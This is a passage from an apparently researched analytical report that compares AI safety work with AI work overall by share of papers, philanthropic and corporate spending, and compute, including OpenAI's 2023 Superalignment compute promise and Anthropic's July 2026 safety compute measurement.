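This number includes some irrelevant papers and excludes some safety research. Toner and Acharya estimated what percentage of the papers in each cluster was relevant, and applying their percentages leaves about 12,500 papers, or 0.7% of the total. They also doubted that reward learning fitted well under safety, since much of that work aims to make robots more responsive to their users. But they left out every safety topic except these three, as well as safety papers in other clusters. They called the work exploratory, and their data stop in 2021, before the surge in safety papers.

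The "1 to 3%" is therefore a fair summary of what people knew in early 2024 about papers published up to 2022. It doesn't measure budgets, even though the same article calls for companies and governments to spend a third of theirs on safety.

### What AI companies publish

Counts of papers from leading companies and universities give much higher shares. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With the help of a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of them, or 12.5%, as research on safety and reliability. That category includes policy work and studies of harm from products already in use.

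Safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities', but the exact shares are uncertain. Strauss and colleagues list 383 safety papers and 2,157 generative AI papers for the companies, and 795 and 6,104 for the universities. These figures add up to 9,439 only if the generative AI totals exclude the safety papers. In that case, safety's share is 15% for the companies and 12% for the universities. If the generative AI totals include the safety papers, the shares are 18% and 13%.

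Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, compared the share of safety research at three of the companies over time. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He had Google's Gemini model estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then classified each item as safety or not and fitted a curve to each company's safety share.

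Anthropic's share fell steadily. This surprised Finke, who concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023. OpenAI's share rose, and he thought the company did better than its critics claim. Google DeepMind's share rose slightly, although much of its output dealt with applications and experimental capabilities.

Finke was cautious about these results. A blog post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers, and he weighted every item equally, regardless of how much work it took. The companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did. He also thought Anthropic's safety research might have held steady while its product teams began to publish more.

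Readers raised more serious objections in the comments on Finke's study. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't collected. Finke agreed to add it in a later version. The omission makes Anthropic's share too low. If the company moved more of its safety posts to that blog over the years, that alone could have produced the downward trend.

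Another reader objected that Google DeepMind does far more general science than the other two companies. It can publish this work freely, which lowers the safety share but doesn't show how the company divides its work on language models. The same reader argued that the companies publish little of their research on making frontier models more capable, so public sources can't answer Finke's question. Finke replied that he would have expected companies to publish successful results after about six months. The reader answered that this rarely happens, but that many companies still publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful.

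### How publication bias changes the share

Selective publication can make a company's ratio of capabilities to safety papers very different from its ratio of projects. Suppose a company has C capabilities projects and S safety projects, and publishes a fraction p of its capabilities projects and a fraction q of its safety projects. The ratio in its publications is then (C/S) × (p/q). If it has ten capabilities projects for every safety project, and publishes 5% of its capabilities projects and 50% of its safety projects, the published ratio is 10 × 0.05/0.5, or 1 to 1. Safety would make up half of its papers but 9% of its projects.

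Nobody outside the companies knows p and q, but there are signs that p has been falling. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that the company holds back papers it considers strategic for six months. A researcher there told the Financial Times that he or she could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. (That 2017 paper introduced the design behind most current language models.)

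A six-month embargo would distort only the most recent part of a trend, but papers that are never published distort all of it. If Google DeepMind now withholds more of its capabilities research, the safety share of its published papers would rise even if its researchers were doing the same work as before. This could explain some of the slight rise that Finke found.

Companies hold back safety research too. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told Finke that they found it harder to get permission to publish, and Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publicise findings that could hurt sales. Much safety work, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, also never becomes a paper. When Semafor covered ETO's first edition, its reporter noted that technology companies would say safety is built into their other work. Counting only published papers could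 therefore make safety's share look too large or too small at a particular company. On balance it probably makes the share look too large, because the methods behind a stronger model are usually worth more to a competitor than the methods for testing it.

### Papers as a measure of effort

| Count | Papers included | Years | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 1.9 million in AI clusters | Up to 2021 | 0.8% |
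| ETO, first edition | 1.2 million on AI, in English | 2017–2022 | 2% |
| ETO, second edition | All AI articles in English | 2018–2023 | 2% |
| Calculated from ETO's Almanac | 1.84 million on AI, in English | 2019–2024 | 3% |
| Conference study | 11,979 at ICLR and ICML | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI, from 11 institutions | 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5% |

Safety's share of papers tends to be higher at the institutions that build or study the most capable models than across all AI research, and higher in later years than in earlier ones. The share is a reasonable guide to what researchers who publish choose to work on. The conference figures are the best evidence that these researchers have shifted towards safety, because the same model classified papers from the same venues in every year.

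The share of papers about safety is only a rough guide to how much effort goes into it. A student's test of a chatbot's weaknesses and a report on a model that took hundreds of people a year to build each count as one paper. Capabilities work at companies often leads to a product instead of a paper. ETO's count also includes papers by many people who spend only part of their time on safety. This helps explain why about 3% of the world's AI papers are about safety, while full-time technical safety specialists are probably between 0.3% and 1.2% of machine-learning researchers.

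At leading AI companies, safety seems to make up a larger share of published papers than of staff. Safety accounts for 15 to 18% of the papers that Strauss and colleagues collected from five companies. By Olson's rough count, 3.4% of employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety, or 5.7% of non-sales employees if 40% of the workforce is in sales. The two counts cover different companies and define safety differently, and Olson's employee total includes lawyers and recruiters, who don't write research papers. But the difference is large enough that companies probably publish safety research more readily than capabilities research.

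## How does spending on safety compare with spending on AI as a whole?

In 2025, philanthropic funders gave about $566 million to AI safety. For every dollar they gave, Anthropic alone spent about $7 on training models, and the largest technology companies invested between $440 and $495 in chips and data centres for AI. A journalist could quote either number as the ratio of AI spending to safety spending, but the second is more than 60 times the first, even though both use the same safety figure.

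### One safety total, seven denominators

The $566 million is the sum of the 2025 grants in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's main funders, last updated on 1 November 2026. The total covers eight funders' grants for research, policy, training and similar work, and excludes what AI companies, governments and universities spend from their own budgets.

The figures available for comparison with safety spending vary in quality. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs from press reports, and cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's total costs at $34 billion, relying on audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified.

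The figures for investment in AI companies and for technology companies' AI-related capex are rougher estimates from EA Crux Project's *Pre-TAI Capital Deployment*, an online analysis based on company filings, announced commitments and projections. The last row of the table uses Epoch AI's estimate that worldwide AI capex will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

| Compared with | Amount | Arithmetic (in $ millions) | Ratio |
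|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model training, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 4,100 ÷ 566 | 7 to 1 |
| Anthropic's total costs, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 9,700 ÷ 566 | 17 to 1 |
| OpenAI's cloud computing, 2025 | $16 billion | 16,000 ÷ 566 | 28 to 1 |
| OpenAI's total costs, 2025 | $34 billion | 34,000 ÷ 566 | 60 to 1 |
| Investment in AI companies, 2025 | $100 billion | 100,000 ÷ 566 | 177 to 1 |
| AI capex of the largest technology companies, 2025 | $250–280 billion | 250,000–280,000 ÷ 566 | 442–495 to 1 |
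| AI capex worldwide, 2026 | $1 trillion | 1,000,000 ÷ 566 | 1,767 to 1 |

The ratio rises 244-fold from the first row to the last. Part of the final jump occurs because the last row compares AI spending and safety funding from different years. Manifund's table implies that the same group of funders, with a few new ones, will give about $1.85 billion in 2026, and dividing $1 trillion by that gives a ratio of 540 to 1.

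Nvidia's revenue from data-centre chips is another possible denominator. Every $100 billion of it adds 177 to the ratio. This revenue is a narrower measure than capex because it leaves out buildings, power supplies, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Its timing is also slightly off. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, which can then take weeks or months to install. Some chips sold in one year are therefore not used until the next.

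### Company costs, fundraising and commitments

Of the seven denominators, Anthropic's training costs are the closest measure of capabilities spending. But the 7 to 1 ratio compares one company's spending with charitable giving to the whole safety field, so it is far too low for the industry. The training figure probably also leaves out the salaries of Anthropic's researchers, since Epoch AI counts staffing separately from compute.

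A company's total costs include salaries, sales, administration and the chips used to answer customers' questions. OpenAI's ratio in the table is more than three times Anthropic's only because OpenAI spent more. The safety figure excludes both companies' own safety budgets, so the ratios don't show which company neglects safety. The two companies' combined costs give a ratio of 77 to 1, which still leaves out Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers.

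The money AI companies raise from investors is a poor measure of what they spend. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI raised $122 billion that March, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). Those two rounds total 330 times the 2025 grants. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that months later Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Fundraising totals also exclude spending that companies pay for out of revenue.

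Comparing Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power with a year of grants gives even larger ratios, but they are meaningless because Anthropic will pay the money over many years, and only if the suppliers deliver. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported that Anthropic had $518 billion of such commitments, most of which it could not cancel. A month later, Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The resulting ratios are 915 to 1 and 1,413 to 1.

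### Why capex overstates spending on capabilities

Most spending on AI is capital expenditure, so critics have good reason to look at it when they want to show how little the world spends on safety. But only a small part of it pays for making models more capable.

Since chips and buildings last for years, the cost to compare with a year of grants is their depreciation, the part of the purchase price that accountants assign to each year. If an asset lasts L years and loses value evenly, each year's depreciation is the sum of the last L years' purchases divided by L. When purchases grow by a factor g each year, depreciation as a fraction of this year's purchases is

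(1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/g^(L−1)) / L.

The faster companies expand, the more their purchases exceed the cost of the equipment they are using. Epoch AI finds that the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capex by about 70% a year, so g is 1.7. If we assume that equipment lasts five years, the fraction is 0.45. The midpoint of EA Crux Project's range for 2025 is $265 billion, which means a yearly cost of about $120 billion. This correction alone cuts the ratio from 468 to 1 to 212 to 1.

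The leading AI developers also use less than half of the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30%, and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta perhaps another 15%.

Google and Meta use only part of the AI compute they own for frontier AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. The rest was split between Google DeepMind and older products, such as the systems that recommend videos. Meta owned about 10% of the world's total, and outside estimates suggest that about half of that ran its recommendation and advertising systems in mid-2025. Improving recommendations on Instagram isn't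 the kind of capabilities work that worries most safety researchers.

Even the leading developers use many of their chips to serve customers. The share used for research varies by company, but assuming it is half is enough to show the size of the effect.

| What the denominator includes | Amount per year | Ratio to $566 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI capex of the largest technology companies in 2025 | $265 billion | 468 to 1 |
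| The same equipment, with its cost spread over five years | $120 billion | 212 to 1 |
| Half of that, for the five leading developers | $60 billion | 106 to 1 |
| Half of that again, for research | $30 billion | 53 to 1 |

The raw capex figure is about nine times the $30 billion estimate in the last row, which is only a rough guess. The estimate applies a share of the world's compute to the spending of a few large companies. Including electricity, researchers' salaries and capabilities research at smaller developers would raise it. But the five developers used somewhat less than half of the compute, and some of their research is safety research, both of which would lower it.

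Using companies' total reported capex would inflate the ratio further. Amazon's capex, for example, includes warehouses for its delivery business. EA Crux Project counts only the AI-related part, which requires judging how much of each company's capex is for AI, and company accounts may not show this.

### Counting the same chips twice

Adding these denominators together to get total spending on AI would count the same money more than once, as it moves from investors to AI companies to cloud companies to chipmakers.

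Estimates of total AI spending can count the same money more than once. Suppose investors give an AI company $10 billion, which it uses to rent a new data centre. The cloud company that owns the data centre spent $10 billion building it, including $6 billion on Nvidia chips. Adding the $10 billion of investment, $10 billion of cloud bills, $10 billion of capex and $6 billion of Nvidia revenue would give $36 billion, even though the data centre cost only $10 billion.

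Real deals are also easy to count twice, once as the chip owner's capex and again as the renter's costs. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to its rival xAI, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Any worldwide total for AI capex already includes xAI's spending on those chips. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion of costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Microsoft's capex paid for many of the chips OpenAI rented.

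EA Crux Project puts "AI-related capital" in 2025 at about $470 billion, or 830 times the 2025 grants. This total includes technology companies' capex, funding for AI companies, and government AI programmes. It counts some money twice, because AI companies spend much of what they raise on renting the data centres that the capex pays for. The three parts also add up to $400 to $430 billion rather than $470 billion.

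A researcher can avoid double counting by counting spending at only one point in the chain. Capex better measures how fast the world is building AI infrastructure, while AI companies' own costs better measure what frontier model developers do with it. For companies such as Google that both own chips and develop models, the researcher still has to estimate how much of the infrastructure their model developers use.

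### What the grant total includes and misses

The numerator, $566 million, is less certain than it looks. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $409 million, or 72% of it. Manifund calculated the $409 million by adding grants from Coefficient's AI fund ($324 million) and its fund for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). The second fund's 2025 total fell by $12 million over two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

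Some of the money in Manifund's table isn't for AI safety. The table counts all $35 million given by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder on the list. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the fund's recipients by what they work on and finds that about 86% of the money went to AI, so the table's figure for this fund is about $5 million too high.

Funders also give to one another, so some money can be counted twice. Coefficient made a $25.6 million grant in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own, and another fund on the list gives some of its money through Manifund. Manifund's compiler thinks this double counting hardly changes the total. It could matter more in 2026, when several funders on the list are pooling money in a new fund, Lightcone Commons, which expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

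The total is also missing other grants. Coefficient's public database omits some of its grants, and Manifund leaves the 2025 entry blank for Astralis Foundation, which distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The total also excludes some smaller funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, whose 2025 grants came to about $7 million.

Safety spending in a given year can also look too large because funders often record a multi-year grant all at once. BlueDot's $25.6 million covers three years, so only about a third of it pays for a single year's work. Treating the full price of a data centre as one year's cost overstates AI spending in the same way.

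Other estimates of philanthropic funding are lower. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 model of future giving, starts from $410 million a year for a strict definition of AI safety. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a rough guess of $150 to $250 million for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's published grants unless it uses a much narrower definition. At the $200 million midpoint, the ratio of technology companies' capex to philanthropic safety funding would be 1,325 to 1 instead of 468 to 1, so the choice of funding estimate alone can change the ratio almost threefold.

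### Adding safety budgets inside companies

Grants are the easiest part of safety spending to find, since many charitable funders publish what they give. AI companies pay for their safety teams out of general funds, and outsiders mostly have to guess how much they spend.

*Safety Spending at Scale* puts the internal safety budgets of frontier AI companies at $400 to $700 million in 2025. The estimate includes interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, red-teaming, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Including this training could change the total considerably, because companies also use it to make chatbots more helpful and easier to sell.

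The staff numbers give a rough check. At an assumed $1 million a year each for pay, office space and compute, the 373 safety staff in Olson's tally of four companies would cost $373 million a year, slightly below the bottom of the range. Safety researchers who run large experiments could easily cost several million dollars a year each.

Anthropic's spending on compute suggests that the total has since become much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If half of that went to R&D, and safety research used 6% of that half, the share Anthropic estimated for one week in July, then safety research used about $270 million of compute in six months. At that rate, one company's safety compute would cost almost as much in a year as all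 the grants in Manifund's table for 2025. Half is only an illustrative figure, but if a quarter went to R&D, safety compute would still cost about $270 million a year.

The next table adds the guesses for 2025 to Manifund's grants and compares each total with two denominators from the previous section. The last row also includes government spending at the top of EA Crux Project's range.

| Safety spending in 2025 | Total | Compared with $265 billion of capex | Compared with $30 billion of research |
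|---|---|---|---|
| Grants only | $566 million | 468 to 1 | 53 to 1 |
| Grants and $400 million inside companies | $966 million | 274 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| Grants and $700 million inside companies | $1,266 million | 209 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| The same, and $200 million from governments | $1,466 million | 181 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

A modest internal budget is therefore enough to halve the ratio. Leaving out internal budgets also makes the comparison lopsided, because the safety spending that remains comes almost entirely from charities, while the AI spending comes almost entirely from companies. Philanthropy would look tiny beside almost any large industry.

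There is still an argument for counting grants for independent safety research separately from companies' own safety spending. Independent researchers can publish findings that embarrass a company and work on problems that no company would profit from solving. Readers who care about outside scrutiny might want to know how much the world spends on it, and the grant total measures that better than a combined figure.

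### What company accounts add

Company accounts should be the best source for a single company's ratio. They have included figures for Anthropic since 26 October 2026, when the company published *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale.

Anthropic's prospectus allows a better estimate of the company's total spending, which outsiders previously had to piece together from leaks. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Its operating costs must therefore have been about $17 billion, of which 53% went to compute and infrastructure.

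Operating costs are a better measure of AI spending than net losses, which can include accounting charges that involve no spending. Anthropic's net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion, almost five times its operating costs, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Mowshowitz explains that the company's value had risen, which forced it to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares. Similarly, $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025 was an accounting charge, according to Dina. OpenAI's net loss for 2025, $60.4 billion, was also far larger than its $34 billion in costs.

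The compute figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much went to safety. Anthropic might use the money from its share sale for infrastructure, operating costs and staff, among other things, but these categories don't separate safety from other work either. A safety researcher's salary is a staff cost, and the chips she uses are infrastructure. US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total spending on research and development, but not a separate figure for safety.

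Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty doesn't require them to spend a particular amount on safety. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, thought that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company has reason to be modest about spending that brings in no revenue when it writes for investors, and to emphasize that spending in its public statements about safety.

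### Government spending as a separate numerator

Government spending on AI safety is easier to compare with government spending on AI as a whole than with technology companies' budgets. EA Crux Project estimates that governments spent $100 to $200 million on AI safety in 2025, including work on technical standards, military research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. It puts spending on all government AI programmes at about $50 billion that year, so the ratio is between 250 and 500 to 1. Both figures are guesses. The ratio is close to that of technology companies' capital spending to philanthropic grants, but this is a coincidence.

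Individual programmes are better documented, but it can be hard to tell whose money they spend. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, is a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and two of the funders in Manifund's table, but nobody has published how much each gave. Counting the whole fund as government spending would overstate what the British public pays, and adding it to the grant total could count some philanthropic money twice.

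The fund is also only part of the institute's work. McAleese counted 50 technical safety staff there, whose salaries would appear in its running costs rather than in the fund.

In October 2026, Nvidia promised compute "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than any funder in Manifund's table gave in 2025 except Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy. But the compute probably costs Nvidia less than that to provide, since it makes the chips. Anyone adding the pledge to a total has to choose between the market price and Nvidia's cost.

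### Whether safety funding is keeping up

If the funders' plans for 2026 hold, their safety grants will more than triple in a year, from $566 million to $1.85 billion. OpenAI's compute spending is growing almost as fast. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, compared with $16 billion in 2025. OpenAI would then spend $27 on compute for every $1 of safety grants, compared with $28 in 2025. If Anthropic's operating costs in the second half of 2026 match those in the first, they would total $34 billion for the year, or $18 for every $1 of safety grants, compared with $17 in 2025.

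If technology companies again increase their AI capex by 70%, safety funding would grow faster than capex, and the ratio of capex to safety funding would fall from 468:1 to about 243:1. However, safety funding would only match the growth of the two companies that many safety researchers watch most closely.

These results depend heavily on three funders, whose plans make up 78% of the expected $1.85 billion. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million. Its "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, and the foundation had not published a list of the programme's grants by 1 November. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had set a target of $200 million but has since taken down the page that stated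 it.

The July 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Growth in safety funding could therefore stop if a few existing donors changed their minds. If the funders gave only half of what Manifund expects, the ratio of OpenAI's compute spending to safety grants would nearly double in a year, from 28:1 to 54:1.

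## What share of their compute do AI companies give to safety?

Anthropic used about 6% of its R&D compute for safety research over eight days in July 2026. That was probably 2 to 4% of all the compute it used. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for safety. OpenAI has since grown so much that keeping this promise would now probably take less than 1% of its compute.

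### The wording of OpenAI's promise

OpenAI promised a share of its compute to safety when it set up its Superalignment team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote that the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

"To date" fixes the total in July 2023, so chips that OpenAI obtained later don't count. "Secured" is less clear, because it could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using or also those that suppliers had agreed to deliver later. The second reading would make the promise much larger if OpenAI had signed contracts for several years of growth.

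OpenAI's pledge of 20% "over the next four years" runs until July 2027 but includes no timetable. It is also unclear whether the 20% is a share of chips or a fixed amount of computing. OpenAI could lend its researchers a fifth of its July 2023 chips for all four years, or it could give them a fifth of what those chips can do in one year, spread over four. The second option would provide a quarter as much computing.

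The stated purpose was narrower than safety in general. OpenAI described making current models such as ChatGPT safer, and dealing with misuse, bias and disinformation, as existing work that would continue alongside the new team's, so teaching ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't count towards the 20%. But OpenAI didn't reserve the compute for the new team. It called the team its main research bet and expected many others to contribute, so testing a method for supervising superhuman AI would count even if an engineer elsewhere in the company did it.

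The announcement's opening paragraph is less precise. In it, the company introduces the team and then promises 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort", so many readers took the 20% to be the team's budget.

Other accounts left out that the 20% was a share of a fixed total. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power it "has secured over the next four years", omitting the words "to date". A reader could take that to include everything OpenAI would buy by 2027. Leike's own tweet, quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), was even less specific: "20% of compute is not a small amount".

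### How growth shrinks the promise

An example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and its compute then tripled every year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 2023 to 2025. It would have 100 units in the first year, then 300, 900 and 2,700, for a total of 4,000 over the four years.

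The table shows what share of this compute would go to aligning superintelligence under five readings of the promise. The second row assumes that by July 2023 OpenAI had already contracted for 100, 200, 300 and 400 units in the four years, and bought the rest later.

| What OpenAI owes | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all its compute, however much it buys | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
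| 20% of the compute already under contract for each year | 20% | 13% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| The use of a fifth of its July 2023 chips, or 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 20 units in total, 5 each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 units in total, 1 in each of the first three years and 17 in the last | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The first reading, which is how many people remember the promise, would require OpenAI to give safety 800 units of compute, while the last two would require 20. Only the first is clearly wrong, because it ignores the words "to date".

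If total compute doubled every year instead of tripling, the share made up by a constant 5 units a year would fall more slowly, but it would still drop from 5% to 0.6%.

A small compute budget in the first year wouldn't by itself have shown bad faith, because OpenAI's research plan probably needed most of its compute later. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it on a large scale. The early work was to develop a training method, check the resulting model and test the whole process on deliberately misaligned models. That work also needs compute, but probably much less than running many automated researchers.

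### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. Days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), in which half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI divided its compute among teams every quarter. Between allocations, researchers could ask for extra compute, called "flex" compute internally. According to the sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for it, even though the team had far less than the promised 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn's questions.

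The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, before a staff revolt brought him back. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Several thought Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to get more.

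Kahn's sources were anonymous because, they said, they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, so readers can't judge how much each of them knew. Nobody gave him a figure for how much compute the team received. Leike made the same complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Even if every detail of Kahn's account is accurate, it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise as written. The team closed 10 months into the 48-month period. At that point, OpenAI would have owed about 4 of the 20 units in the example if it had planned equal instalments, and less than 1 if it had planned to provide most of the compute in the last year. One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or "1% or 2%" for three years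 and most of the compute in the fourth.

In that last phrase, the source was describing a timetable that the wording allowed, not what the team got. A report that a team had received 1 or 2% of OpenAI's compute would mean little without the total it was a share of and the date of that total. In the second year of the example, a full instalment would be 1.7% of the company's current compute, but 1.7% of its July 2023 compute would be about a third of an instalment.

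The refused requests for compute are stronger evidence against OpenAI than its failure to deliver the 20%. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute later, it could have told the team so, and it would have had little reason to close the team before the large experiments began.

### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already answered Leike's public criticism with a post that thanked him and said the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work as its models became more powerful. They wanted to concentrate on testing the models then in development. This was a shift away from the kind of work OpenAI had promised the compute for, which was finding theoretical ways to make much more powerful models safe.

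Later in 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. The company replied that it had promised "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured to AI safety" over several years. It said it was keeping the commitment, which it had always meant for safety efforts across the company rather than for one team. Altman posted the same explanation.

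OpenAI was right that its announcement had not reserved the compute for one team, but the announcement had reserved it for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than "AI safety". The senators' question also failed to mention that the pledge covered a share of a fixed total of compute. OpenAI's reply indicated this only with the words "had secured", which few readers would have noticed.

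A later disclosure by OpenAI suggests how much the broader wording could matter. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and said new safety monitoring would add about 20% to its compute use. This 20% is unrelated to the promise. It is also an overhead, measured against the compute used for other work rather than the total. If jobs that use 100 units need another 20 for monitoring, monitoring takes 20 of 120 units, or about 17%.

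In the growth example, OpenAI has 2,700 units in the promise's fourth and last year, from July 2026 to July 2027. If it monitored jobs that use 100 of them, less than 4% of the total, a 20% overhead would take 20 units that year. That is as much as the promise, on its smallest reading, requires over all four years. If monitoring counts as AI safety, OpenAI could keep the promise in its 2024 form without giving alignment researchers any compute.

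### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic released its figure in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. It also released measurements of how much of its AI R&D its models carry out and how well it oversees its AI agents. According to Wheatley, Anthropic wanted the public to be able to see where a developer puts its effort and how that changes over time.

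Anthropic calculated that about 6% of the R&D compute it used from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research. As IT之家 reports, Anthropic left out any work that improved both safety and capabilities. It also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content. It therefore called the 6% a conservative estimate.

Either omission could be large. If another 10% of Anthropic's R&D compute (an invented figure) went to work that serves both safety and capabilities, counting that work would bring the safety share to 16%. Researchers disagree about whether to count it, since a company could then describe much of its ordinary product work as safety.

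Anthropic also reported that safety's share of the AI R&D that relied on AI was about 12%, double its overall share. This AI-based work can have used at most about half of the R&D compute, because 12% of anything larger would exceed the 6% that safety received overall. If it used a quarter, safety research got 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest.

The difference likely arises partly because the rest includes training new frontier models, which takes huge amounts of compute and counts as capabilities work. Safety researchers who have AI agents write code and analyse results use an amount of compute closer to what their colleagues in capabilities use.

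Safety's share of R&D compute can jump from one week to the next when a large training run starts or ends. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute a week, 6 of them for safety and 40 for training one large model. If the training ends and the company uses those 40 units to serve customers the next week, R&D compute falls to 60 units and safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, although safety researchers still use 6 units. An average over a year would even out most of these jumps.

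Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. This is plausible, because a researcher can often study a finished model without training a new one. But it explains a low share only if safety researchers get the compute they ask for, and people close to OpenAI's Superalignment team say that team didn't. Readers could better tell whether a low share reflects low need if companies also published how much compute their safety teams requested and received.

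### From R&D compute to all compute

Anthropic's figure is the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety research. Comparing it with a figure for a whole company requires knowing what share of Anthropic's total compute goes to R&D. Multiplying the two shares gives safety research's share of the total.

Anthropic's costs give a rough idea of R. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. Training was therefore 42% of its expenses, but it must have been a larger share of its compute, because the total also includes salaries and other costs. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure made up 53% of Anthropic's operating costs. If the proportion was the same in 2025, training used about 80% of the company's compute that year.

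By July 2026 it had probably fallen, since Anthropic's sales were growing fast and customers need chips too. Two assumptions cover most of the plausible range:

| Assumed share of Anthropic's compute used for R&D | Safety research as a share of R&D compute | Safety research as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
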